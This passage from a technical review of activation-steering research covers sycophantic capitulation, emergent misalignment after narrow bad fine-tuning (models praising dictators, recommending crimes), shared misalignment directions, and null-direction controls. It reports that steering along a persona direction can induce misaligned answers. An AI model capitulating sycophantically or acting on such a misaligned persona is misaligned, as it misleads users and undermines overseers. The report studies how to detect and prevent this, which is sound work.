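| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals. The share of replies that committed to no answer also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so an increase in non-committal replies doesn't explain the drop. Because most reversals remained, the direction is at most one contributor to capitulation.

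Removing the direction had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only the interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes the 4.8-point reduction seen in Qwen2.5-7B. Removal therefore did less in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. The changes in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 2.7, so the data can't show that removal worked better in the larger one.

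The study concludes that the quality of a probe predicts whether removing its direction will change behaviour. The clearest evidence is the contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but these models also differ in their training, and Llama fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations both with and without removal. Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the threshold at 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers had reached their spending limit and didn't test removal. They predict that removal would have no effect.

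Matching within questions also introduced a confound. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so a reversal and a non-reversal on the same question always followed different types, such as an appeal to an expert and an expression of disappointment. The direction may therefore partly reflect the type of objection. When the researchers computed a separate direction within each type, these directions had positive cosines with one another in every model, between 0.10 and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests a modest shared component.

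### Emergent misalignment and the persona subspace

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. As Nadaf recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this. The effect evidently depends on what the examples imply about their author as well as on the code itself.

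Nadaf tested whether this kind of fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has. The comparison of reckless and cautious speaker descriptions over identical responses, described earlier, gave a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf saved these subspaces before fine-tuning any model, so fine-tuning couldn't have produced them.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every training step. He stopped removing it before testing, so the test measured what the model had learned without access to the subspace. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to questions outside finance 27.7% of the time. With the subspace removed during training, the rate was 0.0% across 2,100 responses. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%.

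The subspace overlaps with the Assistant direction described earlier (average cosine 0.565), so removing it might have worked by changing the default Assistant. Nadaf repeated the experiment after making the subspace perpendicular to that direction, and the rate was again 0.0%.

Nadaf also ran the opposite test, adding the subspace's main direction to the original model without fine-tuning. When the added vector was 10%, 20% and 30% of the usual activation length, 0.0%, 5.6% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned, and at least 98% stayed coherent. Random vectors of the same lengths produced no misaligned answers. At 50%, the measured rate fell to 5.4%, but only because few responses were still coherent, and 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

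Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers was much less effective, lowering the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for how misalignment forms than for how a trained model expresses it. However, this removal may also have been too weak, since it acted at only three layers.

Restricting the weight updates worked even less well. Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradients to keep fine-tuning updates from moving along the subspace, but the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The restriction blocks only direct writing along the subspace, so it plausibly failed because training could write something else to the residual stream, which the model's existing layers then turned into the persona component.

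Nadaf also edited weights so that they no longer wrote along the subspace, then extracted the persona structure from the edited model again. About 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Pushing the edited model along the persona direction made it favour misaligned answers at the same strength as before. All these edits used the same method of translating the subspace from activations into weights, so a different method might work better.

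The main result has two serious limits. It comes from one model, and the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, as the share of reckless answers to financial questions fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf points out that this had to happen if alignment rose everywhere, because the judge scored both behaviours on the same scale. But the experiment therefore can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to play a bad character. Nadaf didn't test the model's general capabilities after this training.

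The random subspace is also a weak control. Four random dimensions out of 5,120 hold on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace holds much more. Nadaf's control shows that removing four random dimensions isn't enough to prevent misalignment, but it doesn't test whether removing four other dimensions that the model uses heavily would prevent it.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

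Earlier evidence suggested that different bad datasets lead models to the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that, in 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing it from that fine-tune and two others of the same model suppressed misalignment across them. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

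Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77 across layers, compared with −0.04 for the directions from medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the directions from the medical dataset and a version of it rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46, even though the content was the same. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found lower similarities than Soligo and colleagues did, and concluded that the directions are specific to their domains.

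Ordinary cosines also overstate the overlap. After Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the uneven spread of activations in Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine between the directions for financial advice and extreme-sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest overlap, between code and medical advice, was 0.27. For comparison, repeating the fine-tuning on insecure code with different random seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

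Both groups also removed directions from fine-tuned models. The table compares their results with Nadaf's. The three studies used different questions and judges, so each result is best compared with the starting rate in its own row.

| Study and training data | What was removed | Before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, financial advice | Persona subspace, during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
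| Nadaf, already misaligned model | Persona subspace, while answering | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, medical advice | Model's own direction, best group of layers | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, medical advice | Model's own direction, all layers | 21.4% | 3.1% | not reported |
| Li and colleagues, medical advice | Model's own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% | not reported |
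| Li and colleagues, medical advice | Direction from the insecure-code model | 4.48% | 15.28% | not reported |

Some of the drop behind the 3.1% figure may come from responses that stopped making sense. Drake and Eberstadt count a response as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and removing the direction at all layers made the model less coherent.

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment in Li and colleagues' medical model and didn't reduce it in Drake and Eberstadt's. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction causes all emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues' finding still holds for datasets that resemble one another, such as different kinds of bad advice.

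Drake and Eberstadt also tested a persona vector built without any misaligned fine-tune. Adding it produced misalignment in all three models they tried, but removing it from the medical model didn't reduce misalignment. The vector can cause misalignment, but the medical model's misalignment doesn't seem to depend on it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for features from sparse autoencoders. In the Qwen and Gemma 2 models tested, steering against the features that induced misalignment most strongly failed to suppress it across domains.

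Pushing a model away from a direction during training can increase the behavior it is meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 28% in the 32B version. They suggest that training compensates by moving the model further along the direction. Nadaf's method prevents this by setting the component along the direction to zero, whatever the training does.

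Even if two models share a direction, different parts of each model might produce it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five for every fine-tune. If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. However, the overlap might arise because heads with large outputs rank highly after any fine-tuning.

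Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and the chosen heads beat all ten sets in every model. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Copying their outputs from one fine-tune into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but it comes from nine questions with 16 responses each. All three datasets consist of advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether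 a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

### Reading partial and null results

When removing a direction has little effect, the model may not use that direction, or it may have a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several examples of backups compensating for a removed part, which researchers call self-repair. In one well-studied circuit, which predicts the right name to finish a sentence, a backup attention head takes over when researchers remove the main ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, other layers partly compensated for the loss of a layer.

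Backups can be hard to find because some do little until the main components are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main heads first and looks for heads whose importance then grows. This method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of about 0.94. When the researchers instead removed other heads whose loss harmed performance just as much, the AUROC was 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

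Researchers can also use ablation to look for backup directions. They remove the first direction, fit a new one to the activations that remain, and then remove both. Suppose a model capitulates 30% of the time, and this falls to 28% when only direction A is removed and 27% when only direction B is removed. If removing both lowers it to 5%, then either direction was enough to sustain most of the capitulation without the other, which removing only one would not have revealed.

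A partial effect has the same possible explanation, since a behaviour may depend on several directions. The percentage reduction also varies with the starting rate, so Nadaf's drop from 27.9% to 17.7% doesn't show that 36% of the misalignment depends on the subspace. On the log-odds scale, the drop is 0.59. The same shift would lower a rate of 90% to 83%, a reduction of only 7%. A small percentage reduction in a very common behaviour may therefore reflect as large an internal change as a big reduction in a rare one.

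Large effects can mislead too, because removal may damage the model in general. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damaged models so that their language resembled that of people with aphasia, then removed a direction associated with the damage. After removal, the models' answers often no longer matched the intended impairment, but the same removal also harmed the language of undamaged models, so the researchers rejected the conclusion that the damage worked through that direction. Similarly, a drop in misaligned or sycophantic answers after removal is weak evidence if the model's other answers also get worse.

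Damage is more likely when a projection of zero is unusual for the model. Suppose the projection on an honesty direction averages 11 for honest answers and 9 for dishonest ones. Setting it to zero moves every activation by about 10, which is five times the difference between the groups. Setting it to the overall average of 10 would erase the same difference while moving each activation by only about 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats deletion as one point on a scale of doses and compares it with the normal range of activations.

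This may also explain how removing a direction can increase the behaviour it is named after. If a model's projection on a misalignment direction is usually −2, removal raises it to 0, which is the same as steering towards misalignment with a strength of 2. Li and colleagues' medical model may have had negative projections on the insecure-code direction, in which case removal would have had the same effect. Reporting the average projection before removal would show whether this happened.

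## Checking that the effect belongs to this direction and not to many others

Suppose adding a "calm" vector makes a model cheat less. If many unrelated vectors would do the same, the experiment is poor evidence that calm caused the change. Researchers therefore repeat their experiments with null directions, which are comparison vectors that shouldn't represent the orientation. Good null directions are hard to build because some are too easy to outperform and others contain much of the vector being tested.

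### Random vectors of equal length

The standard null direction is a random vector of the same length as the direction being tested. In *Steering the Language Axis*, adding a language direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Adding a vector of that length is therefore not enough to switch the language.

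Comparing a vector with random vectors rules out few other explanations, because random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector under test. In the 5,120-entry activations of Qwen3-14B, a cosine of 0.3 with that vector is 21 standard deviations from zero, so no feasible number of random draws will produce one. The vector can therefore outperform 1,000 random vectors even if many other directions work just as well, including ones that partly overlap with it or represent something else.

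*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the effect of a task's function vector with the effects of other directions. In a Qwen model, the function vector had a normalised effect of 0.544, against 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. But three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. With only the random control, the function vector would have looked specific to its task. In a Llama model, the function vector was more selective, with an effect of 0.824 against at most 0.085 for the four comparison directions.

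Two vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, measured how far small pushes at a middle layer of four open-weight models moved the final layer. Pushes along the directions in which activations vary most moved it surprisingly far compared with random pushes of the same length. A difference in means probably lies partly along these directions, so a random vector of equal length may have less effect on the behavior being tested simply because it disturbs the model less overall.

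### The Jacobian and matching by KL divergence

The Jacobian describes how strongly a model responds to a push in each direction. It is a matrix J with one column for each entry of the activation and one row for each output. The outputs here are the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by approximately Jv. For a toy model with two activation entries and two logits, take

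J = [2, 0; 0, 0.1].

The push (1, 0) raises the first logit by 2, while the equally long push (0, 1) raises the second by only 0.1.

A Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where researchers compute it, and it differs between contexts. For example, Ostrow and colleagues describe a prompt that adds the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how later layers process everything else.

To compare directions fairly, researchers can adjust their strengths until they disturb the model equally. They usually measure the disturbance with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, p, and after it, q:

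KL = Σ p log(p/q).

If two tokens start at 50% each and steering moves them to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.02. Moving them to about 71% and 29% gives 0.1. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives that, for small pushes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *FishBack* (2026) also measures the side effects of steering by KL divergence rather than by the length of the push.

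The KL divergence grows with the square of the push's length, like the damage from weak steering described earlier. In the toy model with equally likely tokens, a push of length c produces a KL divergence of about 0.5c² along the first entry and 0.00125c² along the second. A push along the second entry therefore has to be 20 times as long to disturb the model equally.

Researchers measure this disturbance on unrelated prompts, because matching it on the test questions would partly match the effect they want to compare.

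### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied this control to an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. They computed a difference in means at layer 28 and tested it on 128 questions with two possible answers. The score was the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus that of the sycophantic one. They compared the vector with 960 null directions, 320 from each of three families:

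- random directions, drawn from the whole activation space;
- principal-component directions, random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most;
- sign-randomised directions, which they built from the original pairs after swapping the labels of each pair with probability one half.

For every direction, they searched for the strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They didn't use the sycophancy scores to choose any strength.

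The anti-sycophancy vector raised the score by an average of 4.23, which multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Null directions that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
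| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

Four of the 320 sign-randomised directions had a larger effect than the real vector. The p-value was therefore (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 1.6%, above the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But these four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were close copies of it.

The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average. If the model responded in proportion to the push, they would average zero, because v and −v are equally likely and would have opposite effects. Part of a push's effect evidently doesn't depend on its sign and makes this model a little less sycophantic on these questions, perhaps by weakening a preference for the sycophantic answer. This part explains little of the vector's effect. Adding the vector changed the score by +4.23 and subtracting it changed the score by −3.90, so the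 part that doesn't depend on sign is only about (4.23 − 3.90)/2 = 0.17.

### How shuffled labels rebuild the direction

Randomly swapping the labels within pairs often fails to remove the orientation from the resulting direction. Suppose all 128 pairs have exactly the same difference d between their two activations. If the random swaps reverse 58 pairs and leave 70 alone, the differences add up to 70d − 58d = 12d. This sum is much shorter than the original 128d, but it points in the same direction. Rescaling it to match the original's length or KL divergence then restores its full strength.

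Real pairs differ from one another, so the copy is imperfect. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the direction of the mean difference. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine between a sign-randomised direction and the real one is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the mean direction. If every difference has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along u, A is 0.6. With 100 pairs, random signs leave a typical component of 0.06 along u in a vector of length 0.1. With 10,000 pairs, the figures are 0.006 and 0.01. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs doesn't help.

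For the anti-sycophancy vector, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Across three sets of pairs at seven layers each, all in Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. More consistent pairs produce shuffled vectors that resemble the real direction more closely, which makes this test harder to pass. An average effect near zero, such as Raj found for shuffled vectors, doesn't rule out this problem, because the effects of vectors with positive and negative cosines cancel in the average.

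The p-value is still valid, because if each pair's labels were interchangeable, the true labelling would be one more random draw and could fairly be compared with the others. But a few shuffled directions beating the real one isn't evidence that unrelated directions work as well. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines of the null directions along with the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

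Swapping the labels in exactly half the pairs would cancel whatever all the pairs share equally. Luo and colleagues did this in later experiments, swapping eight pairs in each block of sixteen. But the true labelling can then never be drawn, so the p-value no longer has an exact justification.

### Effect and overlap

The 960 null directions also show how the effect depends on overlap with the vector. Luo and colleagues grouped all of them by cosine:

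| Average cosine with the vector | Angle | Average effect, as a share of the vector's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 90° | 29% |
| 0.12 | 83° | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 73% |
| 0.49 | 61° | 85% |
| 0.69 | 46° | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 97% |

Directions 73 degrees away from the vector had nearly three-quarters of its effect. Matching the directions by KL divergence may be part of the reason. Suppose a null direction consists of 0.3 times the vector plus a perpendicular part that barely affects the output. At equal length, it would have about 30% of the vector's effect. But the perpendicular part adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, so the null direction has to be made about 3.3 times stronger to match the vector, which restores nearly the whole effect.

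Luo and colleagues also computed the direction in which the score rises fastest. The anti-sycophancy vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with it. Directions they constructed to have a cosine of 0.20 with it raised the score by 4.27, slightly more than the vector did. So the vector is neither the only direction that raises the score nor the one that raises it most. This profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups mix the three families, which also differ in ways other than their overlap with the vector.

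### Positive controls and a failed judge

To pass the full SteerCheck test, a vector has to beat all three null families on both its average effect and about the fifth percentile of its effects across the test questions. The anti-sycophancy vector failed the second part against every family. It lowered the score by 1.5 for the question at that percentile.

To check that a vector can pass this test, Luo and colleagues tried two other behaviours, with 512 items each and 999 null directions per family. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. So vectors can pass, but all three passes disappeared in a sensitivity analysis that allowed for labels that were not quite interchangeable. Switching to French is also a much cruder change than becoming less sycophantic. The anti-sycophancy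 result may partly reflect a lack of statistical power, since Luo and colleagues never measured how often the fifth-percentile part of the test would detect a real effect.

They then tried to repeat the anti-sycophancy comparison on free text. Three people rated 1,368 responses to prompts about 64 facts. The user was right in some prompts and wrong in others. When the user was wrong, the vector raised the share of responses that gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and 2 in Qwen, but only the DeepSeek increase was clearly above zero.

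The full comparison with null directions required 246,528 ratings, so they planned to use Gemma-3-27B as the judge. Its macro-F1 score against the human ratings (an average over categories, where 1.0 is perfect) was 0.562, below the 0.80 they had required, so they treated all its labels as exploratory. The human ratings show that the vector can change free text in one model, but whether it does so better than null directions remains untested.

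### Comparing with a rival concept

None of the three null families can detect a confound in the contrast set. In every pair that Luo and colleagues used to build the anti-sycophancy vector, the truthful answer begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A direction that only favours "No" could also beat random directions, and swapping a pair's labels reverses truthfulness and the opening word together. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a similar dependence on the answer format. Its steering vectors beat random vectors of equal length by 4.94 standardised units with the original coding of the answers, but had no advantage when the coding was reversed.

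A more demanding test compares the vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) compared vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed each vector as the difference in activations between a prompt with an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral prompt. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

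Asking for one framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, separating the two by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores together. In all 18 combinations of model, method and strength in the main test, the average advantage of the matching vector over the other vector was reliably below 1/12 of a point. In the Llama and OLMo models, the two vectors sometimes produced identical responses, which usually differed from the model's response without steering.

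The two vectors were similar because both prompts asked the model to apply an ethical framework and the neutral prompt didn't. The part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. During development, three vectors had passed the usual checks, including a comparison with random vectors, even though each was no better at producing its own framework than the vectors for rival frameworks were.

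Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and each moved responses towards its own tone. At twice their natural length, their effects differed by at least 1/12 of a point in every model, so the method can detect a difference. The ethics test used only eight situations for most settings and 32 for the main one, and a second judge agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores. Even so, comparison with a vector built from similar prompts is the most informative of these controls for an orientation. If an "honesty" vector works no better than a "politeness" vector built this way, it probably represents something the two have in common, even when it outperforms random directions.

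### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't single out one direction, however good the controls are. For example, the later layers of the toy model from the start of this report compute an honesty score by adding the second and third entries of the activation. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the activation raises the score by 1, and adding (0, 1, −1) leaves it unchanged because the two entries cancel. Adding both vectors, which is the same as adding (0, 1, 0), therefore also raises the score by 1, even though (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 0, 1).

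The general proof has the same form. For a small steering strength α, steering with v changes the logits by about αJv. Suppose that some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, so that the output ignores it. Then

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

for every number β. This gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect as v, pointing in different directions. The algebra is correct, but it needs a vector n that the output ignores, and the same n has to work for every prompt.

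### Does the output ignore any direction?

Every direction in a language model's activations could have some effect on the logits. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the Jacobian has far more rows than columns, and counting dimensions doesn't guarantee that any vector leaves the logits unchanged.

Measurements suggest that layers respond very weakly to many directions but at least slightly to all of them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed each layer's Jacobian for three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's response to the direction it amplifies most was roughly 100 to 1,000,000 times its response to the direction it amplifies least. This ratio would be infinite if the layer didn't respond to some direction at all. The weak responses compound over many layers, and they estimate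 that only about seven directions matter much from the first layer to the last.

Just before computing the logits, the model rescales the final activation to a standard length, which almost exactly undoes any push along that activation itself. But the final activation is different for every token, so no fixed steering vector points along it in every context.

The matrix that converts the rescaled activation into logits also maps some directions to almost zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found about a dozen such directions among GPT-2's 768 dimensions, along with neurons that write almost exclusively to them. These neurons still change the output because they lengthen the activation, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it and brings the logits closer together. Halving the logits, for example, turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. *Transformers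 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that such neurons had almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 without the rescaling. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that removing some sparse-autoencoder features in the space spanned by such directions changed the model's confidence much more than a random baseline did.

The second requirement, one vector n for all prompts, is harder to meet. Venkatesh and Kurapath define n with a single Jacobian and apply the result to every prompt, although each prompt has its own Jacobian. Suppose each prompt's output depended on only 60 of 4,096 dimensions. If those 60 were unrelated from prompt to prompt, 69 prompts would cover the whole space, and every nonzero vector would affect the output of at least one of them. Real prompts surely have many of these dimensions in common, so directions that matter little across many prompts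 may well exist, but the proof assumes this without showing it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the ignored space doesn't show that the directions in it have no effect on the output. They counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts, found 57 to 139, and treated the rest as having no effect. But a direction in which activations rarely vary can still have a large effect when someone shifts activations along it. And if each prompt contributed one activation, they could find at most 199 directions of variation, whatever the model does. They acknowledge that they didn't check their estimate against the Jacobian.

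### Do the experiments show equivalent vectors?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, then used trained classifiers to score the responses to 100 prompts. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 cutoff they used for equivalence.

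This result doesn't favour their conclusion, because we would expect the same result if v were the only direction that affected formality. Adding a perpendicular vector would then leave formality unchanged, since the combined vector still contains all of v. The added vectors also had length 1, while v kept its natural length. If that length was 10, for example, the addition turned v by less than 6 degrees.

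A second test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. Adding one to v moved the logits 85–105% as much as v itself did in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the logit difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But if every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, from geometry alone. Two perpendicular vectors of length L are √2 × L apart, while v and v plus a perpendicular vector are L apart.

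Steering with v and with the first principal component of the activations gave trait scores that never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations, although the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This is good evidence that very different directions can have the same effect, but only if both vectors steer strongly. If both are weak, the scores could be close because neither vector changes them much.

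The logit measurements show that v changes the output, but not that it changes the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that the vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they give only a graph of trait scores against steering strength, with no numerical comparison of scores with and without v. There is reason to doubt that v changes the trait, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Unless someone chose the signs by looking at the behaviour, about half of the ten components should have pushed their trait the wrong way. With strong steering, their results would then have differed greatly from those of v, but no large differences appeared.

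One result is evidence against equivalence. On prompts like those used to build the vectors, adding a perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by up to about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But they measured the change in standard deviations, so higher variance would make the same change look smaller.

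### What survives

The exact claim, that infinitely many vectors have identical effects on every prompt, remains unproven for real models. The weaker claim that clearly different directions can steer almost equally well is well supported, and the SteerCheck directions did so at 46 degrees from the vector. A steering experiment can therefore rule out many directions, but it leaves a range of them that fit the result about equally well. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to change the behaviour, since any direction in that range will work.

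The existence of other directions that steer equally well matters more for a claim about what the model itself uses. In the toy model, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) steer equally well, but the activations of honest and dishonest answers differ only along (0, 1, 0). A researcher can therefore tell the two apart by also looking at how activations vary without steering.

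## Why a direction that detects an orientation may not control it

In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts as well as differences in means did but steered less than half as well. This is partly because a probe's weights are a filter, which extracts a concept from the activations but need not match the direction in which the concept changes them. Differences in means aren't filters, yet they can also detect a property perfectly while failing to control the behaviour that should follow from it.

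### Made-up countries and medical errors

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet on a set of 100 questions about nonexistent things, the model invented an answer about 70% of the time. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

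The direction meant to produce refusals came from the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. This matrix has one row per token, and adding a token's row to the activation makes that token more likely. The refusal direction is the average row for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average row for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Its cosine with the difference in means was −0.06, compared with about ±0.02 expected by chance.

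Galeone and colleagues built a second detection direction from the same matrix, using words that open cautious answers ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus words that open confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, this cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 and was almost identical before and after instruction tuning. They conclude that pretraining already separates detecting from acting.

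The stable angle may reflect the choice of words in the lists more than anything about the models. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The figure of −0.06 doesn't have this problem, because the difference in means doesn't use a word list.

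The cautious-word direction was still somewhat useful for steering. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, with no wrong refusals on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues then rotated it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions, but they didn't test the unrotated direction on this new set. On the 20 made-up questions they used to choose the angle, every rotation from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%, so the rotation may have contributed nothing.

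The cosine between a detector and a control direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered or how the model ordinarily behaves. Galeone and colleagues tested this with a behaviour that is easy to steer, wrapping JSON output in code-block markers. A direction from the output matrix removed the markers from every answer, and none of 100 random directions did. But the detector for this behaviour, a difference in means, was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled it. Llama-3.2-1B refused all the made-up questions although its cosine was only 0.20.

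In the second case, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu calls a wrong answer overthinking if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe on the last token of each finished answer distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is modest, since always guessing the larger class would score 66.7%, and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking errors. Distinguishing overthinking errors from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

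Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering each type of error with its own direction changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the component common to all error types, from wrong answers towards right ones, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in full, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect. The same code successfully steered refusal.

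Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. So the direction does affect later layers, but changing it doesn't correct the answer. Liu attributes this to overlap between the direction and computation the model needs to answer at all.

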